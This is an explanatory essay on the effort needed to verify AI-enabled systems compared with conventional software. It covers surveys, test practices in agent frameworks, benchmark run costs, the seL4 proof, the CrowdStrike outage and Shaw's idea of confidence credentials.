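Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the effort needed to verify similar systems with and without a learned component. Two teams would have to build the same product, one using machine learning and one not, and record the hours each spent reaching the same level of confidence in it. Few companies would pay for that, and the team without machine learning would probably fail if the product were a person detector. The available evidence comes from comparisons of open-source projects, surveys, and the costs of particular tests.

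### Comparing open-source projects

Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects*, come closest to a direct comparison. They had earlier compared 93 machine learning projects with 92 others and found that the machine learning projects often had longer builds (automatic runs that assemble and test the software after a change) and that some had lower test coverage. They then surveyed 155 practitioners from 47 machine learning projects, 75% of whom expected such projects to have longer builds.

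Longer builds use more computing time, but not necessarily more staff time. Lower coverage could mean that these teams put less work into testing. The practitioners attributed low coverage to complex tests, dependence on data, results that vary between runs and a shortage of computing power. If they are right, low coverage is a sign that teams test their systems less than they need to, and measuring the work they do will understate the extra effort required.

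By contrast, *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) reports average test automation of 77.3% in a sample of deep-learning projects written in Python. It cites an earlier study in which only 37.5% of Python projects had adopted tests, and another in which 62% of more than 20,000 projects in various languages had test cases. Because these baselines differ so much, the comparison provides little evidence about learned components.

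Some researchers count comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly", because these comments tend to predict maintenance work. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) cites a study that found such comments twice as common in machine learning projects as in others. In the paper's own sample, such comments made up 3.95% of comments in language-model projects and 4.10% in other machine learning projects. These counts are rough, because 44% of the 377 flagged comments that the researchers read were false positives.

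Comparing problems within the same project would be fairer, because the programmers and their habits are the same. *Comparative analysis of real bugs in open-source Machine Learning projects* (2022) describes a plan to do this by measuring how long machine learning issues and other issues take to resolve and how large the fixes are. This would still measure the effort spent on repairs, not on verification.

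### What practitioners report

Surveys consistently find that practitioners notice a difference between AI-enabled and conventional software, but a count of reported challenges can't be converted into hours of extra work. *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* (Wan, Xia and colleagues) reports significant differences in testing as well as in requirements, design and process, based on interviews with 14 people and a survey of 342 more in 26 countries. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines 50 papers that drew on more than 4,758 practitioners, and collects over 500 mentions of challenges. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) maps 248 studies and finds that problems with data came up most often.

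More recent surveys suggest that many teams do fairly little verification. Of the 27 AI product companies surveyed for *AlphaEval* (2026), 70.4% relied on developers who tested as a side task, and 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria. People at 63% of the companies had little confidence that updating the model improved the product. The sample is small, but the results fit the suspicion that teams spend less on verification than they need to.

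### Where the test code goes

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) in 439 applications and 39 frameworks for building agents. Over 70% of the testing effort went into parts that behave predictably, such as tools and workflows. The part in which the language model plans what to do received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests.

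Judging by test code alone, the learned component takes the least effort to verify. Hasan and colleagues regard this pattern as a rational but incomplete response to unpredictable output. Programmers write tests where they can state the right answer, which they cannot do for most of a language model's output (the oracle problem). *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) likewise finds that conventional regression tests still dominate, and that tests for misleading documents or multi-step tool use are much less systematic.

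However, counts of test code leave out much of the verification effort, including evaluation by people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of teams relied on people to evaluate their agents.

### The price of testing an agent

Researchers have begun to publish the cost of running language-model agents on benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports 2,000 runs, which cost about $1,600, or 80 cents each.

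At those prices, 2,995 runs would cost $2,400 to $5,500. Repeating them for 12 versions a year would cost $29,000 to $66,000. By comparison, the braking rule's dozen tests cost almost nothing to run.

Testing on longer tasks costs more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, costs several hundred dollars, and that one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to test one agent on the paper's selection from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

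These figures are uncertain. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) finds that published costs differ by a factor of up to 11.7 from estimates based on the amount of text the models processed. The figures also cover only computing. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each of 2,995 results, the judging would take about 500 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost about $25,000, several times the cost of the runs.

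### Labeling and test driving

Measured labeling times are scarce. For *NICHE* (2023), researchers spent about 123 person-hours, or 13 minutes per project, sorting 572 machine learning projects into well-engineered ones and others. At that pace, 10,000 labels would take 2,150 hours, compared with 83 hours at the 30 seconds assumed for the warehouse pictures. Drawing a box around a person is quicker than judging a software project, so labeling time depends heavily on how much judgement each label takes. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, teams in regulated fields that lacked public data spent months collecting and labeling their own.

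Published distances give a rough idea of what test driving costs. Driving the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would take 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. If each car had a safety operator paid $25 an hour, wages alone would come to $275 million. Waymo presumably pays much less for its evidence now that it collects most of its miles while carrying passengers.

### Proving a kernel correct

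Conventional software can also take a great deal of effort to verify. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart). Its developers proved mathematically that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification for every possible input.

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that design, documentation, coding and proof together took about 25 person-years, or about 350 lines of code per person-year. That total includes a lot of research and building new tools, and the group thinks a second attempt would take less than 10 person-years.

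The team's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) puts the total at less than $400 per line, excluding the one-off investment in tools and proof libraries. Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof, cost a third to a half as much. Trustworthy Systems also cites a rule of thumb that a demanding conventional security certification costs $1,000 per line, and says that such a certification would give less assurance. The team has an interest in making proof look affordable, but even by its own figures, high assurance doubled or tripled the cost of the kernel.

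Verification also takes a lot of effort in chip design. *Accelerating Hardware Verification with Graph Models* (2024) cites an estimate that verification engineers spend up to 70% of their time on the verification phase.

Whether AI-enabled systems need more effort therefore depends on which conventional software they are compared with. A team that checks a chatbot may well spend less than a team that proves a kernel correct. But the kernel team gets a proof that covers inputs nobody has tried, and the warehouse team can't currently get such a proof for its detector at any price.

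### A difference in kind or in degree

Conventional verification assumes that a system will keep behaving as it did when engineers tested it. A system that learns while in use breaks this assumption, because the test evidence describes a version that no longer exists. This is the starting point for the view that verifying AI-enabled systems differs in kind from verifying conventional software. On this view, extending the old methods won't be enough, and engineers need new methods and a new theory of verification.

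The argument is convincing for systems that keep learning in service, but weaker for the warehouse detector, which changes only when the team releases a new version. Engineers have always had to test new releases, although more of the evidence from the previous version used to remain valid for the new one.

The National Academies take a middle position. They write that the V-model, the standard process in safety engineering, "needs to be changed", but they keep its three phases and add work to each. The phases are drawn as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right.

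In the National Academies' example, a typical autonomous vehicle has eight computer vision components. Each needs four sets of data: training data, data for calibrating its uncertainty, examples for testing whether it recognises unfamiliar objects, and test data from an independent team. That makes 32 sets to specify and keep current, not counting the examples that show the vehicle when it has left its operating conditions. The National Academies also conclude that today's learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, so more checking alone wouldn't bring them up to those standards.

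Ozkaya argues that AI exaggerates problems software already had. Nahar and colleagues say nearly the same, that machine learning raises new challenges and "exacerbates existing challenges". The two views are not entirely independent, since Grace Lewis, one of Nahar's colleagues, has done research with Ozkaya.

Shaw (2026) writes in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that the statistical basis of language models is "of a different kind" from the uncertainty engineers already deal with, such as variation in input data, and doesn't permit rigorous reasoning. But she also thinks that engineers seldom prove conventional software correct either. They work until it is good enough, and much of what "good enough" means is unwritten.

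She would replace the goal of correctness with confidence that a system is fit for its purpose. For each project, engineers would choose the properties that matter, decide how much confidence each one requires, and pick the most cost-effective combination of techniques. This would put AI "on the same footing as other tools and techniques". They would record what they know in what she calls credentials, each with four parts. For the warehouse vehicle, these might include:

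| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | At most 1 in 1,000 | 95% confidence | Requirement |
| Miss rate | No misses in 2,995 encounters | High | Tests of last month's detector |
| Braking distance at top speed | 1 metre | High | Brake trials on a dry floor |

The same format works for the detector and the brakes, although the second row goes out of date every month.

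Shaw's paper is a keynote talk and contains no measurements of effort, but it helps explain why they are scarce. She says software engineers have never systematically compared the cost and rigour of their assurance techniques. She would like a catalogue that does this, but leaves it as an open problem. Without it, nobody has a good baseline for conventional software either.

The dispute is largely about whether engineers can reason about inputs they haven't tested. The detector looks different in kind from the braking rule, but it differs only in degree from a large conventional system that nobody fully understands.

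### A faulty data file on 8.5 million computers

Two of the three reasons for extra verification, coupling and exposure, also apply when no learned component is at fault. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an updated configuration file for its software. According to Shaw, a flaw in the file caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems, including some at hospitals, banks and airlines, with estimated damages of over $5 billion.

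In her rough summary, the company first explained that it had validated the code in February, that the code had been fine for months, and that it had released only data that night. The company mistakenly treated old evidence as valid after a change to something the code depends on, and heavy use made this mistake far worse.

CrowdStrike identified the flaw within hours and distributed a corrected file, but people had to restart many of the computers by hand, which took days. The repair was still simpler than retraining a detector, which may introduce new errors.

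Shaw's other examples include undeclared consumers and something close to a correction cascade. At a 2026 conference, the engineer Lewis Binns described software that measures wafers in a chip factory. When he changed some data meant only for internal use, other users complained because they had come to depend on it. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble if those users had already compensated for it.

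Uncertainty about untested inputs is therefore the most distinctive of the three reasons.

### When a mistake costs less than a test

The extra effort can also be very small. Shaw points out that handling a failure, or even ignoring it, often costs less than preventing it. She places applications along two axes, the consequences of failure and the degree of automation, meaning how unlikely a person is to notice a problem and step in.

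Suppose the warehouse uses a model to suggest search tags for photographs of spare parts. The model tags 200 photographs a day and gets 2% wrong, and a worker who notices a wrong tag corrects it in 15 seconds. Correcting the errors takes one minute a day, or about four hours in a working year. Checking 2,995 tags at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours, so the team may as well skip the test and let workers correct the tags.

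This works because a mistake does little harm, somebody notices it, and anyone can undo it. If the company later uses the tags to order parts automatically, all three conditions may stop being true. Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on more responsibilities in this way, and that the required confidence should rise as they do.

Easy checking helps even when mistakes matter. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes coding agents as a rare case in which compilers and test suites check the work quickly. AI agents used in insurance, by contrast, get feedback only from delayed consequences such as financial losses. The paper suggests that this difference in feedback may be why companies mostly use agents to save time, which is easy to measure.

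### AI tools that do the checking

AI may also reduce the effort that verification takes. The clearest evidence comes from mathematical proof, where a small program can check each result. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which one person directed a group of models that wrote proofs. In 37 days they made 2,087 commits (saved changes), and the checker accepted no incorrect proofs.

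The person didn't have to read the proofs, but did have to check the overall design and the statements being proved, which is where the project's errors were. The models never kept delivering work for more than 21 hours without hearing from the person. The paper describes its authors' own project, and it claims a saving only where generating proofs is fast, cheap and fallible. Still, proof has traditionally multiplied the cost of software, as it did for seL4, so such a saving could matter a great deal for conventional code.

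Evidence about ordinary programming is more mixed. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews 23 studies and concludes that verification has become the bottleneck. In one of those studies, an experiment with 151 professional developers, AI assistance cut the median task time by 30.7%. When other developers later extended the code without AI, their speed did not differ significantly from that of a control group.

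Verification can become a bottleneck without taking more work. Suppose a feature takes 50 hours to write and 50 to verify. If AI cuts the writing time by 30.7%, verification rises from 50% to 59% of the total, although it still takes 50 hours. Verification work does grow if programmers use the saved time to write more code.

Haque, Ingale and Csallner, in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, found that the share of AI agents' proposed code changes that include tests rose from 31% to 52%, but they didn't evaluate the quality of those tests. Buggy code can pass a test that has the wrong expected answer, so somebody still has to check the expected answers against the requirement.

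In chip design, a model can choose which simulations to run. *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (2025) finds that shorter verification time is the main benefit researchers cite, but that the models require extra computation, including for retraining. EarlyEval applies a similar idea to agents by predicting whether a run will succeed before it finishes. In tests on three benchmarks, it used far fewer steps and largely preserved the agents' scores and rankings.

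Such a predictor is a learned component, so its users have to keep checking it. If it halves the effort of a run, but the team still completes one run in ten to compare the results with the predictions, the saving falls from 50% to 45%. This is worthwhile as long as the predictor works for new agents. Checking a language model that grades answers can take more effort, as it did in Judge's Verdict.

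These tools probably help most with work that already has a reliable check. If the vehicle's ordinary code takes 10 hours to verify and the detector takes 100, AI tools that halve the time for the code and cut the time for the detector by a tenth would reduce the total from 110 hours to 95. The detector would then take 18 times as long to verify as the code, up from 10 times.
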